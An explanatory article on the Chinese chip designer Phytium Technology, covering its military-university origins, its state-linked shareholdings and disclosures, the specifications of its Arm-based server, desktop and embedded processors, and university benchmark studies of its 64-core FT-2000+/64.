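# Phytium Technology: Origins, Ownership and Processors

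## Company records: from a military university's processors to a CEC affiliate

Phytium Technology (飞腾, FeiTeng) is a Chinese processor designer based in Tianjin. It sells chips for servers, desktop computers and embedded devices such as industrial controllers. Its processors grew out of work at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha. Phytium's largest shareholder is China Great Wall (中国长城), a listed computer maker controlled by the state-owned China Electronics Corporation (CEC). Phytium itself is not listed, so most of what outsiders know about its ownership comes from China Great Wall's mandatory disclosures.

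An instruction set is the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. Software built for one instruction set will not run on another without rebuilding or translation, so the choice of instruction set determines how much existing software a new chip can use. Two chips with the same instruction set can have quite different circuits, so a designer can use a foreign firm's instruction set and design the circuits itself.

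A core is a unit on the chip that runs its own stream of instructions. Its clock speed, in gigahertz, is how many billions of times it ticks per second. Scientific users care most about gigaflops, or billions of calculations on decimal numbers per second. A million gigaflops make a petaflop. Sixteen cores at 1.8 gigahertz, each finishing four of these calculations per tick, have a theoretical peak of 16 × 1.8 × 4 = 115.2 gigaflops. Real programs fall short of the peak because cores spend time waiting for data.

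Chipmakers label their manufacturing processes in nanometres. The number once measured a feature of the circuit and is now closer to a generation name, but a smaller number still generally means more transistors in the same area and less power for the same work. Phytium owns no factory, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, such as TSMC in Taiwan.

### The processors before the company

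A team under Professor Xing Zuocheng developed the FeiTeng processors at NUDT. Some accounts say the first generation could run programs built for Intel's Itanium 2 server processor, but this is disputed. The second generation, the FT64, combined an ordinary processor with a 64-bit stream processor, which applies the same operations to long runs of data. NUDT used the FT64 as an accelerator in the YinHe supercomputers it built, where it took over repetitive arithmetic from the main processors.

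The FT-1000 was a more conventional server chip. It had eight cores running at 0.8 to 1 gigahertz, was made on a 65-nanometre process and used SPARC, an instruction set from the American firm Sun Microsystems. Each core could switch among eight instruction streams, for a total of 64. The FeiTeng team drew on OpenSPARC, the name under which Sun had published the designs of two of its own processors. The later of these also had eight cores and 64 streams. The next chip, the FT-1500, also used SPARC but had sixteen cores running at 1.8 gigahertz and was made on a 40-nanometre process. Figures for its peak performance range from 115 to 144 gigaflops.

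Both chips were used in record-setting supercomputers, but American processors did most of the calculating. Tianhe-1A, the NUDT supercomputer in Tianjin that ranked as the world's fastest in late 2010, had 2,048 FT-1000s beside 14,336 Intel Xeon processors and 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors. The FT-1000s made up fewer than one in eleven of these chips and ran the service nodes, which handle tasks such as log-ins while other nodes run users' programs. Tianhe-2, three years later, had 4,096 FT-1500s. Even at the higher estimate of 144 gigaflops each, they provided about 0.59 petaflops, roughly one per cent of the 54.9 or so petaflops from the machine's Intel chips. Designing a working server processor and running part of a very large machine on it was still a real achievement for NUDT.

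The next FeiTeng chips, which Phytium sold, were compatible with Armv8, the 64-bit instruction set of the British firm Arm. The company records contain no explanation of why the designers left SPARC. A likely reason is software, since by the mid-2010s Arm dominated the phone market and had a growing body of programs, while SPARC was shrinking along with the Unix servers that used it. The Next Platform, a trade publication, took roughly that view in August 2015 when it compared Phytium's choice of Arm with the rival effort to build Chinese servers around IBM's Power designs. China Great Wall also described Arm as the international mainstream when it presented Phytium to investors in 2017, but it was promoting Phytium after the decision, so this is not evidence of why NUDT's engineers chose Arm.

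### When Phytium began, and who founded it

The Next Platform's article also said that Phytium was founded in 2012 and based in Guangzhou. China Great Wall, then still named Great Wall Computer (长城电脑), published different registration details when it first planned to buy a stake in the firm. Its 2017 notice to the Shenzhen stock exchange, *关于与华大半导体签署《股权转让框架协议》收购天津飞腾部分股权暨关联交易的提示性公告*, gives the founding date as 21 August 2014 and the registered address as Tianjin's Binhai New Area. The notice deserves more trust on these points because a listed company's board vouched for it, while the article mentioned them only in passing, when Phytium had almost no website.

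The earlier year may reflect when the design work began. Phytium's research director, Charles Zhang, presented a 64-core processor at a Silicon Valley conference in August 2015, and The Next Platform reported that the design had been under way for three years. The company was then one year old, so the project probably predated it, though the filings don't show whether it began inside NUDT or in a predecessor firm in Guangzhou.

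Sources also differ on who founded Phytium. The company names CEC, the Tianjin Binhai New Area government and the Tianjin Advanced Technology Research Institute. Business registration records and the 2017 notice list the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin instead of the institute. The notice gives the shareholders as the Center (33.33%), a Binhai technology investment group (31.67%), China Zhenhua Electronics (21.46%) and Huada Semiconductor (13.54%). Zhenhua and Huada were both CEC companies, so both versions include CEC.

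The Center's third of Phytium was 200 million yuan of registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to a company and that determines their shares in it. By 2021 the Tianjin institute had replaced the Center on the shareholder list, with exactly 200 million yuan. The matching amounts suggest that either one body transferred the stake to the other or the same holding was listed under a new name. Phytium's current company history seems to name today's shareholder in place of the original one in its account of 2014.

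The difference matters because of NUDT, which built the supercomputing center with the Binhai New Area, according to the 2017 notice. In its early years, Phytium's largest single shareholder was therefore an institution with a military parent. The institute's tie to NUDT is weaker on paper because it rests on the inherited stake. The Binhai investment group belonged, through intermediate companies, to Tianjin's state-assets commission, and was linked to NUDT through the local government's part in building the center. CEC had no ownership tie to the university, but it brought money and an electronics industry that Phytium could sell into.

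### The stake that moved around inside CEC

Rick Merritt, a reporter who interviewed Zhang by phone after the conference, described Phytium as a startup inside CEC, which he said had 70,000 employees (*China Server Upstart Hits Spotlight*, 2015). People still repeat versions of this description that call CEC the controlling shareholder, but the shareholder lists support a weaker claim.

In 2017 the two CEC companies, Huada and Zhenhua, held 13.54% and 21.46% of Phytium, or 35% together. China Great Wall first agreed in outline to buy only Huada's stake, but two years later it decided to buy both. 中国长城's *第七届董事会第二十二次会议决议公告* (2019), the record of a board meeting on 26 August 2019, gives the price as 116.9 million yuan for Huada's stake and 185.3 million for Zhenhua's, 302.2 million in all. An appraiser had valued Phytium's net assets at 623.6 million yuan, which put a 35% share at 218.3 million,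 so China Great Wall agreed to pay about 38% more than the appraised value. The board justified the price by citing Phytium's potential and China Great Wall's own strategy. Five of the nine directors abstained because of their connection to CEC, the group behind both the buyer and the sellers, and the other four approved the deal.

Although the purchase was large, it did not increase CEC's stake in Phytium. It combined two holdings under one listed company, in which outside investors own most of the shares.

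China Great Wall's stake then fell in two steps. *飞腾增资或多方支持，定增最大阻碍将清理*, a note by the Cinda Securities analysts 鲁 and 罗 (2021), reproduces the shareholder table before and after a new round of investment. Before that round, a limited partnership with Phytium's name in its title had taken a tenth of an enlarged company, which cut China Great Wall's stake to 35% × 0.9 = 31.5%. The partnership's name and legal form suggest a vehicle for staff shares, but the table does not list the partners. In August 2021 ten more investors paid 259 million yuan for new shares amounting to 11% of the company. Existing shareholders kept 89% of their former percentages, which reduced China Great Wall's to 31.5% × 0.89 = 28.035%.

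| Holder | March 2017 | Before the 2021 round | After the 2021 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEC companies (Huada and Zhenhua, later China Great Wall) | 35.00% | 31.50% | 28.04% |
| National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, later the Tianjin institute | 33.33% | 30.00% | 26.70% |
| Binhai technology investment group | 31.67% | 28.50% | 25.37% |
| Partnership bearing Phytium's name | none | 10.00% | 8.90% |
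| Ten investors of 2021 | none | none | 11.00% |

The plan had allowed for more dilution than this. 格隆匯's *中國長城(000066.SZ):天津飛騰擬引入戰投 公司放棄優先認繳出資權*, a news digest of China Great Wall's September 2020 announcement, reported that new investors could take up to 15%, which would have reduced China Great Wall's stake to 26.775%. China Great Wall chose not to use its right to buy new shares to protect its percentage.

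The new investors partly explain that restraint. They included China Development Bank's venture arm and other state funds, companies linked to Alibaba and Baidu, and affiliates of Inspur, Lenovo and Unigroup, computer makers that compete with China Great Wall. A chip supplier owned outright by one computer maker would be an awkward partner for its rivals, and stakes of around 1% each gave those rivals a reason to build machines around Phytium's processors. The investors paid about 3.14 yuan per yuan of registered capital, compared with the 1.44 yuan China Great Wall had agreed to in 2019. The newer price valued the whole company at about 2.35 billion yuan. 鲁 and 罗 pointed out that this valuation was already a year old, carried over from the 2020 plan.

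### Largest shareholder or controlling shareholder

Chinese company law counts a shareholder as controlling if it owns more than half the capital, or if it owns less but has votes enough to sway shareholder resolutions heavily. China Great Wall plainly fails the first test. After the 2021 round the Tianjin institute and the Binhai group together held 52.07%, enough to outvote it on ordinary business even with the partnership and all ten newcomers on its side. (This assumes that votes follow capital, the default in law, from which a company's articles may depart.)

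Changes to a Chinese limited company's articles or capital need two-thirds of the votes, so shareholders with more than one-third can block them. The CEC companies had this veto if they voted together with their 35% of Phytium, but lost it when dilution reduced their stake to 31.5%. Neither CEC nor China Great Wall appears to have paid to get it back. A parent that wanted tight control of Phytium would probably not have let the veto go unless it had other means of control.

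In 2017 Phytium's legal representative, the person with authority to sign for the company, was Rui Xiaowu, then the chairman of CEC. 中国长城's *2024年年度报告* (2025) records that Li Xuan, a senior vice-president of China Great Wall, sits on Phytium's board of directors. Li also runs the subsidiary that makes China Great Wall's computers and servers. China Great Wall's finance chief, Song Jindi, who used to work in CEC's finance department, is a supervisor at Phytium, a role that involves monitoring the directors and the accounts but carries no vote on the board. Such posts are typical of an influential shareholder, but they do not establish control, which depends on how many directors Phytium has, who appoints them, and whether any shareholders have agreed to vote together.

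China Great Wall has consistently presented itself as a minority shareholder in Phytium. In its 2020 announcement, it called itself a 參股股東 (a shareholder with a minority holding) and said the new investment would not change which companies its consolidated accounts covered. Consolidated accounts combine the sales, costs and debts of a parent and the companies it controls. When an investor has influence over a company but does not control it, the investor usually reports only its percentage of that company's profit or loss, as a single line. The analysts 鲁 and 罗 nevertheless called Phytium a subsidiary of China Great Wall in the same note that gave the holding as 28%.

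CEC has an indirect stake in Phytium through China Great Wall. 中国长城's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026) lists two companies under CEC's control among China Great Wall's shareholders, one with 39.35% and the other with 0.78%. Apart from Hong Kong's central clearing house, no other named investor holds as much as 1%. The combined 40.13% is ample for control of China Great Wall, so CEC can direct how China Great Wall votes its whole stake in Phytium. CEC's claim on Phytium's profits is much smaller, at most 40.13% × 28.035%, or about 11.25%, if China Great Wall still holds the same percentage of Phytium as in 2021. The 2021 table identifies no other Phytium shareholder as a CEC company.

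"CEC affiliate" is a fair description, but the shareholdings do not establish that CEC controls Phytium. State control in the wider sense is much easier to defend, because the three original blocks still held about 80% of the capital after the 2021 round. All three trace back to public bodies, one central, one municipal and one that NUDT helped to build, though their interests may differ. The last full public shareholder table dates from 2021, but *业绩大幅改善，围绕飞腾 CPU 布局 AI 算力* (曹, 2026), a May 2026 note from the broker Pacific Securities, still listed China Great Wall as the largest shareholder.

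### What the accounts reveal about the business

Because China Great Wall does not consolidate Phytium, outsiders have only partial information about Phytium's finances. The clearest figures are also the oldest, the audited results for 2016 that 长城电脑 reported. Phytium had revenue of 19.5 million yuan and an operating loss of 21.9 million, but a net profit of 0.2 million, so about 22 million yuan must have come from outside its operations. 长城电脑's notice does not break that income down, though Chinese companies at the time commonly booked government grants as non-operating income. Net assets were 599.9 million yuan, almost exactly the 600 million of registered capital. More than two years after its founding, Phytium's chip business was still small relative to its shareholders' money.

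China Great Wall's 2024 annual report lists Phytium as its second-largest supplier and the only related party among its top five. Its purchases from Phytium that year came to 451.3 million yuan, 23 times Phytium's total revenue in 2016. That figure is a rough minimum for Phytium's 2024 sales, but it does not show whether the company made a profit, because the cost of designing advanced processors can keep a growing chip firm unprofitable for years.

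The records for 2025 contain less information about Phytium. The notes to China Great Wall's (中国长城) accounts for that year, *财务报表附注*, show that it owed Phytium 77.1 million yuan in unpaid bills at the end of December, up from 3.7 million a year earlier. Larger orders late in the year or slower payment could explain the increase. China Great Wall's share of the results of all its associates and joint ventures was 59.9 million yuan, but that total includes holdings other than Phytium, so it can't be used to estimate Phytium's own profit.

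The purchases also show that the two companies depend on each other unevenly. Phytium's chips made up 3.74% of what China Great Wall, Phytium's largest shareholder, bought in 2024. In its annual report, China Great Wall describes servers built on Phytium's S5000C as its main product for the next three to four years, but it also says it added machines with processors from Huawei's Kunpeng line, Hygon and others to win more tenders.

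## Design disclosures: the processor lines from FT-1500A to S5000C-E

Nearly all the public specifications of Phytium's processors come from the company's own conference slides, white papers, data sheets and press notices. Trade reporters and WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, mostly repeat these figures. Outsiders can check the core counts far more easily than the power ratings.

In the older names, the number after the slash is the core count, so the FT-2000/4 is a four-core desktop chip and the FT-2000/64 is a 64-core server chip. In 2020 Phytium switched to letters: S for servers, D for desktops and E for embedded devices. The core designs have their own numbers, from FTC660 to FTC862.

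Most of the table comes from Phytium's 2020 white paper on its products and its *飞腾解决方案级认证用户指南 V1.0* (2025), a guide for firms seeking product certification. The S5000C's clock speed and core count come from a server maker's product sheet, EVOC's *EIS-2210-FT 19"2U机架工业服务器*. A dash means that these documents give no figure.

| Chip | Year | Cores | Core design | Process | Clock (GHz) | Power | Purpose |
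|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-1500A/16 | 2014 | 16 | FTC660 | – | 1.5 | 35 W typical | Servers |
| FT-1500A/4 | 2014 | 4 | FTC660 | – | 1.5–2.0 | 15 W typical | Desktops |
| FT-2000/64 ("Mars") | Shown 2015 | 64 | FTC661 | 28 nm | 2.0 | 120 W | Servers |
| FT-2000+/64 | 2017 | 64 | FTC662 | 16 nm | 2.0–2.3 | 100 W typical | Servers |
| FT-2000/4 | 2019 | 4 | FTC663 | 16 nm | 2.6–3.0 | 10 W | Desktops |
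| S2500 | 2020 | 64 | FTC663 | 16 nm | 2.0–2.2 | 150 W typical | Servers |
| D2000 | 2020 | 8 | FTC663 | 14 nm | 2.3–2.6 | 25 W | Desktops |
| S5000C | 2024 | 64 | FTC862 | – | 2.1 | – | Servers |
| D3000 | 2024 | 8 | FTC862 | – | 2.5 | – | Desktops |
| S5000C-E | By 2026 | 80 | FTC862 | – | Over 2.6 | – | Servers |
| FT-2000A/2 | – | 2 | FTC661 | – | 1.0 | 3 W typical | Embedded |

Sources disagree about some figures in the power column. Typical power is what a chip draws under an ordinary load, while thermal design power is the heat its cooling system must be able to remove. For the S2500, Phytium's data sheet, *腾云 S2500高性能通用微处理器数据手册* (2021), lists 136 watts typical and 200 watts thermal design power, while the white paper lists 150 watts typical. WikiChip's *FT-2000+/64* gives that chip a thermal design power of 96 watts, less than the 100 watts Phytium calls typical, so one of those labels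 is probably wrong.

Some of the dates are also uncertain. The white paper dates mass production of both FT-1500A chips to 2014, but *Chinese Chipmaker Unveils Speedy 64-Core ARM Processor* (Feldman, 2016) dates their release to March 2015. Even the later date is only about seven months after Phytium's registration, another sign that design work began before the company existed. The white paper credits the development team with more than twenty years of work. WikiChip dates the FT-2000+/64 to 2019, but Phytium dates it to 2017. Computer makers launched a group of servers with the chip in May 2019, which may explain the later date.

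The FT-2000/64 may never have become a commercial product. Phytium showed the design in 2015 and a prototype server in 2016, but Feldman could not tell whether the chip was for sale. The 2020 white paper omits it from the product list and treats the FT-1500A/16 as the generation before the FT-2000+/64. The FT-2000/64 still matters because Phytium has described its layout in more detail than that of any later chip.

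### How Mars fits 64 cores together

*Mars*, Zhang's slides for the August 2015 Hot Chips conference, describes a core that takes in up to four instructions per clock cycle and can run them out of order. If one instruction is waiting for data, the core runs later ones that don't need its result. A buffer with room for 160 instructions keeps track of the original order, so that the program produces the same results as if they had run in sequence. Each core has 32 kilobytes of cache for instructions and another 32 for data. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, because main memory is slow.

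Four cores share a second, larger cache of 2 megabytes. Two such groups make up what Phytium calls a panel, which has eight cores, 4 megabytes of shared cache, two directory control units and a switch that connects it to the rest of the chip. The chip has eight panels in two rows of four, for a total of 64 cores. By Zhang's dimensions, the panels take up about 509 of the chip's 640 square millimetres.

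The switches form a grid, or mesh. A message spends three ticks at each switch, so one that starts in a corner panel takes three ticks to reach a destination there and fifteen to reach the opposite corner. Zhang's average of nine ticks is for messages that start in a corner panel. Messages from the middle of the grid cross fewer switches on average.

Each panel also has a nearby companion chip with 16 megabytes of third-level cache and two channels to main memory. The companions appear to be separate from the main chip, because the slides describe a link between them that uses extra pins, and a note on delays excludes the wiring on the circuit board. WikiChip's *Mars I* also treats them as separate, though The Next Platform thought they were part of the main chip. The 640 square millimetres therefore exclude all 128 megabytes of third-level cache. The 120 watts probably exclude the companions'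 power, since Zhang listed that figure with the main chip's dimensions.

The layout makes nearby data much faster to fetch. A core gets data from its own cache in about 2 nanoseconds, from the cache it shares with three other cores in 8, from the nearby third-level cache in 36 and from the nearest main memory in 70. At 2 gigahertz a clock cycle lasts half a nanosecond, so fetching data from the nearest main memory takes about 140 cycles.

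Two cores can hold copies of the same value in their caches, and if one changes its copy, the other must not keep using the old value. Mars divides memory among its sixteen directory control units, each of which records which caches hold copies of the data in its share. Before a core changes a value, it sends a request to the responsible unit, which has the other copies marked as out of date. Only the caches that hold copies receive a message, because with 64 cores, announcing every change to every cache would clog the mesh. When a core needs data that another cache already holds, that cache can pass it on directly, which saves a trip to memory.

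The memory bandwidth given on the slides, about 204.8 gigabytes per second, is the total for sixteen memory channels and is twice what the cores can receive. Each companion chip's link to the main chip carries only 12.8 gigabytes per second for reads and 6.4 for writes, so the eight links together can deliver 102.4 gigabytes per second to the cores.

### Peak speed

Each core has two units for decimal arithmetic, and each unit can start a combined multiply-and-add, which counts as two calculations, on every tick. That makes four per core. For Mars the peak is:

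64 cores × 2.0 GHz × 4 operations per tick = 512 gigaflops

For the FT-2000+/64 it is:

64 cores × 2.3 GHz × 4 operations per tick = 588.8 gigaflops

Both results match Phytium's published figures. The whole 15% increase comes from the faster clock. The S2500's data sheet still lists four operations per clock cycle, and at 2.1 gigahertz the same calculation gives 537.6 gigaflops, which is lower than its predecessor's figure.

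Zhang ended his 2015 talk with plans for a stronger core that would do more arithmetic per instruction and run more than one instruction stream at a time. Five years later, the S2500 still did no more arithmetic per instruction than the earlier core, and WikiChip lists the FT-2000+/64 with one instruction stream per core.

*Loongson 3C6000 Server CPU* (Institute of Computing Technology, 2025) gives a peak of 844.8 gigaflops for a rival Chinese chip with 16 cores at 2.2 gigahertz. That is 24 floating-point operations per core per clock cycle, six times Phytium's figure. The Loongson is newer than the 64-core Mars, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that core count is a poor guide to performance in scientific computing. It is a better guide for office and web servers, which handle many small, separate requests and do little floating-point arithmetic.

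### From eight memory nodes to one

The FT-2000+/64 kept the eight panels but moved the memory controllers onto the main chip and dropped the companion chips, along with their third-level cache. The 16-nanometre process made room for this. According to WikiChip, the chip has 6 billion transistors in 370 square millimetres, compared with 4.8 billion in 640 square millimetres for Mars.

Each panel, with its own memory controller, now formed a NUMA (non-uniform memory access) node, a group of cores that reaches its own attached memory faster than memory attached to other groups. *NUMA-aware FFT-based Convolution on ARMv8 Many-core CPUs*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues at NUDT (2021), describes the FT-2000+/64 as eight such nodes of eight cores. A core can use the memory of any node, but a request to another node has to cross the mesh, which sharply reduces the rate at which data arrives.

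This leaves programmers with extra work. If a program spreads its data evenly across the nodes, seven in eight memory requests go to a remote node. Huang and colleagues rearranged an image-recognition calculation so that its most time-consuming step read from local memory. This made the calculation up to 1.84 times as fast, but most buyers of office servers will never rewrite their software this way.

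The S2500 again divides memory by panel, and its data sheet recommends placing closely related tasks in the same panel. The chip also brings back a third-level cache, of 64 megabytes. Its main advance is that two, four or eight chips can run as one machine under a single operating system, with up to 8 × 64 = 512 cores. Each chip has four links to other chips, each with four lanes of 25 gigabits per second, for a total of 50 gigabytes per second before overheads. The chip's own eight memory channels can supply about four times as much. In an eight-chip machine, each chip can link directly to at most four of the other seven, so some requests must pass through a chip in between. A 512-core S2500 server therefore has the same distance problem as the FT-2000+/64, but over longer distances.

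Phytium (2026) says the 80-core S5000C-E has a single NUMA node, so the operating system sees one pool of memory and programmers no longer need to decide which part of the chip should hold which data. This is convenient, especially for software written for other processors. The chip still has a mesh, so some cores are physically farther from memory than others. A designer can get a single node despite this by spreading every program's data over all the memory controllers, so that each core has roughly the average delay. Phytium says the single node reduces delays but has given no figures like those on Zhang's slides, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

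According to the same notice, which announces an industry award, performance is more than 50% better than in the previous generation. If the previous generation is the S5000C, the extra cores and higher clock speed explain the whole gain. Both chips use the FTC862 core, and going from 64 cores at 2.1 gigahertz to 80 at 2.6 raises the number of cores multiplied by clock speed by 55%. Phytium also sells the S5000C-M, a version for small 5G base stations that it designed with the operator China Mobile.

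### Desktop chips and built-in security

The FT-2000/4 replaced the FT-1500A/4 in 2019. Phytium claimed that it had about twice the computing performance and used a third less power. The top clock speed rose from 2 to 3 gigahertz, which accounts for half of the performance gain, and the newer core and faster memory presumably supplied the rest. The D2000 doubled the number of cores and left most of the chip unchanged. According to Tom's Hardware, it fits the same motherboards as the FT-2000/4, which spared computer makers a redesign, but its power rating rose from 10 to 25 watts. The D3000 of 2024 also has eight cores, of the newer FTC862 type. The guide of May 2025 calls the D3000 the mainstream desktop chip and does not list the D3000M, another model in the D series.

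With the FT-2000/4, Phytium introduced a standard of its own for security functions, the Phytium Security Platform Architecture (PSPA). Lu and Wang (2019), in *中国长城（000066）*, a note for the broker Dongxing Securities, relayed the launch announcement and its list of supported Chinese ciphers:

- SM2 uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The owner signs a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
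- SM3 turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint.
- SM4 scrambles data with a secret key that sender and receiver share.

Ordinary software can run all three, but dedicated circuits do it faster and leave the cores free for other work.

The white paper describes the ciphers as part of a larger security scheme. Some of the chip's cores can be reserved for security, with resources that ordinary programs cannot reach. When the computer starts, a fixed starting point inside the chip checks the first piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If someone has altered a piece, the check fails. While the computer is running, the reserved cores keep checking the programs on the other cores. On a four-core chip, reserving even one core takes a quarter of the processor away from ordinary programs.

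The scheme addresses a real weakness, since a virus that controls the operating system can switch off security software running on it. But PSPA is Phytium's own standard, so compliance means only that a chip meets the company's own rules. Customers must also trust the isolated part of the chip, which is hard for them to inspect.

The FTC663 core also has a more specific defence, against attacks such as Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. Spectre and Meltdown, made public in 2018, used the traces this leaves to read secret data. According to the S2500 data sheet, users can restrict this prediction or turn it off. Turning it off would slow the processor a great deal, and Phytium describes it as a measure for extreme cases.

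### The embedded and XPU series

Phytium's embedded chips are for equipment where low power matters more than speed. The 2020 white paper lists the two-core FT-2000A/2 as the current product and the E2000 and E3000 as planned successors. Phytium also sold the FT-2000/4 with a lower clock speed or fewer active cores for such uses.

Phytium now lists an XPU series beside the S, D and E lines and says it develops AI processors, but its company profile gives no XPU specifications. An earlier X series consisted of companion chips for the main processors. *飞腾的 2021*, Phytium's review of that year, describes the first, the X100, which adds a graphics processor, a video decoder and connections for screens, disks and USB devices. Desktop machines needed such a chip because the D2000 has no graphics processor.

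### What Phytium planned and what it shipped

CnTechPost's *Chinese chip designer Phytium announces server CPUs based on 16nm process* (2020) reported that Phytium planned to release a 7-nanometre S5000 in the third quarter of 2021 and a 5-nanometre S6000 in 2022. Neither appeared on time, and Phytium lost TSMC as its manufacturer in the meantime. The certification guide dates the S5000C to 2024 and does not list an S6000.

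Shilov's *Chinese Phytium's New CPU Claimed To Rival Arm's Neoverse N2* covers a later core, the FTC870, which Phytium compared with the N2, an Arm server design. None of the chips in the table uses the FTC870. A reader's comment under the article quotes a Chinese report that the S5000 was originally planned for 2021 with up to 80 FTC860 cores. The 80-core chip that eventually arrived, the S5000C-E, was up to five years late and used a different core.

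Phytium has also become less open about its designs. In 2015 Zhang published cache sizes, delays and the dimensions of a panel. In January 2026 Phytium (2026) described the S5000C as having "strong controllability, superior performance, enhanced security, and exceptional reliability". Neither that notice nor the one for the S5000C-E specifies a manufacturing process.

### How independent are the designs?

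Phytium calls its approach "independent innovation in core technologies". Whether that description is fair depends on the part of the chip and on what Phytium bought from Arm.

Arm sells two main kinds of licence. One gives the customer a finished core design to build a chip around. The other, an architecture licence, lets the customer design its own cores, as long as they carry out Arm's instructions correctly. According to Zhang's slides, Mars used an Armv8 architecture licence. CDRinfo's *Chinese Firm Unveils 64-core CPU* (2016) also reported that Phytium had licensed the architecture and designed the cores itself.

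The technical details support this. *China Shakes Up ARM Servers* (Merritt, 2015) called the Mars cores custom. They handled four instructions per clock cycle, while Arm's largest designs at the time, the Cortex-A57 and A72, decoded three. A relabelled Arm core would not fit that description. The panels, the directory scheme and the link to the companion chips also appear to be the work of Phytium, or of the NUDT team before it. This evidence is strongest for the 2015 generation. For the FTC862, the public evidence is largely Phytium's statement that it developed the core itself.

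Much less is known about the licence. The 2020 white paper calls it permanent, but Phytium has not published the contract, price or conditions. WikiChip's *Phytium Technology* describes the firm as fully licensed without citing a document, and The Next Platform inferred a full licence from the chip's compatibility. There is better evidence for another Chinese company, because Arm (2016) itself announced that Huaxintong, a joint venture between Guizhou province and a Qualcomm subsidiary, had taken a multiyear Armv8 licence.

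If "permanent" is accurate, Phytium can keep designing Armv8 chips without asking Arm to renew its permission. The white paper's claim does not extend to Armv9, the successor that Arm introduced in 2021, and the 2025 guide describes all its listed server and desktop chips as Armv8-compatible. Phytium could add its own circuits, but software makers would have little reason to support instructions found only on Phytium's chips. Arm's instruction set is open, as *国产CPU首次在5G扩皮基站实现规模化应用* (Chen, 2025) calls it, in the sense that many companies can license it, but Arm owns it and decides how it develops.

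Loongson made the opposite choice. Its 3C6000 uses LoongArch, a Chinese instruction set, which removes the dependence on Arm but means the chip cannot directly run software built for Arm. Phytium's white paper supports the choice of Arm with a count of maintenance changes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. Version 5.3.7 had 1,468 changes for 64-bit Arm, 1,329 for the x86 instruction set of Intel and AMD, and 114 for SPARC, which the FeiTeng team had used before. Phytium has an interest in the comparison, but the gap between Arm and SPARC is large, and it is a good practical reason for Phytium to design its own cores around Arm's instruction set.

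## Measurements: benchmark results and use in supercomputers

Benchmarks are test programs run under recorded conditions to measure how fast a processor does real work. Much of the published research on Phytium's chips comes from NUDT, and it mostly concerns the FT-2000+/64, the 64-core server chip of 2017, and how to write faster programs for it. For example, *Performance Evaluation of Memory-Centric ARMv8 Many-Core Architectures* (2021), by Fang, Liao and two colleagues, all at NUDT, evaluates the chip's caches and memory. *wrBench*, a set of small programs, compares the chip with two other Arm server processors, Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and the ThunderX2, but measures only how quickly data moves through their caches.

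### Why four cores were less than twice as fast as one

In *Characterizing Scalability of Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplications on Phytium FT-2000+ Many-cores*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2019) tested a very common operation in scientific computing. Four of the five authors worked at NUDT and the fifth at the University of Leeds. A sparse matrix is a table of mostly zeros, such as a record of who knows whom in a social network. To multiply it by a list of numbers, the program multiplies every non-zero entry in each row by the matching number in the list and adds up the results for that row. The usual storage format keeps only the non-zero entries and their positions. This saves space, but the program has to jump around the list to find the matching numbers, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Its speed therefore depends mainly on caches and memory.

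The team used 1,008 matrices with between 100,000 and 200 million non-zero entries. They divided the rows among one to four threads (streams of instructions), each on its own core, and repeated each run until the timing settled to within 5%. All four cores belonged to one group, which shares a 2-megabyte cache. On average, two threads were 1.50 times as fast as one, three were 1.77 times and four 1.93 times.

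To find out why, Chen and colleagues recorded cache misses and other events inside the chip. They then fitted a regression tree, a model that repeatedly splits the cases by whichever property best separates high speedups from low ones. The model selected three properties: how unevenly the threads shared the work, how much cache misses increased with four threads, and how much the number of non-zero entries varied from row to row.

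Dividing work unevenly between threads slows a job because it finishes only when the slowest thread does. With one matrix, a single thread received more than 99% of the non-zero entries, and four threads were just 1.02 times as fast as one. Switching to a storage format that divides the entries into equal tiles raised the speedup to 1.47. Across all the badly unbalanced matrices, the same change raised the average speedup from 1.63 to 2.02. That is still only about half the ideal speedup for four cores, so uneven work was not the main problem.

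The shared cache mattered more. Each thread loads its own data into it and can push out data that another thread still needs. Chen and colleagues tested this by moving the four threads to four different groups, so that each had a cache to itself. The average speedup rose from 1.93 to 3.40. This is the most convincing result in the study because the chip, the matrices and the number of threads stayed the same.

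Cache size may explain only part of the speedup. On one matrix, the speedup rose from 1.35 to 3.61 while the cache miss rate fell only from 30% to 25%, which seems too small a drop to account for the whole gain. Cores in the same group also share the route from their cache to memory, so using cores from different groups probably reduced congestion on that route too.

Sharing sometimes helps because one thread can use data that another has fetched. On a matrix where the threads used the same parts of the list, four threads in one group ran 2.24 times as fast as one.

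Spreading threads out works only while other cores are idle, because a program that uses all 64 cores has no spare caches. For programs that use every core, the team made an artificial matrix and reordered it so that neighbouring rows used the same parts of the list. This raised the speed on 64 threads from 15.9 to 27.3 gigaflops, which is 4.6% of the chip's peak of 588.8. Most processors, not just Phytium's, run far below their peak on sparse matrices, so the peak is a poor guide to performance on this kind of work.

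The paper also briefly compares the FT-2000+/64 with an Intel Xeon E5-2692, the model in Tianhe-2, on a single matrix. The Intel chip sped up in proportion to the number of threads up to four, then hardly at all, because it had reached the limit of its memory. The FT-2000+/64 gained little up to four threads, then sped up almost in proportion up to sixteen. That fits the cache explanation if the later threads ran in new groups. A test on one matrix against an Intel chip from 2013 is not enough to rank the processors.

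### Keeping data nearby

The study by Huang and colleagues dealt with the longer distances between the chip's eight NUMA nodes. Five of its six authors worked at NUDT and one at the University of Pittsburgh. They studied convolution, in which an image-recognition network slides small filters across an image and adds up the weighted values at each position. This step often takes more than 80% of the network's computing time.

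The Fourier transform can reduce the arithmetic. The program transforms the images and the filters, multiplies the results, and transforms the product back. An earlier program for Arm chips, wFFT, spread the data evenly over the eight nodes, so every stage kept fetching from distant memory. Huang and colleagues' program, nFFT, gives each node an eighth of the multiplications. The initial transforms write their results directly into the memory of the node that will use them, so the multiplication reads only local data.

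Some distant traffic remains, because the original images and the final results are still spread over all the nodes. The team also tried keeping the multiplication results local. This usually made the multiplication faster but the whole calculation slower, so they dropped it.

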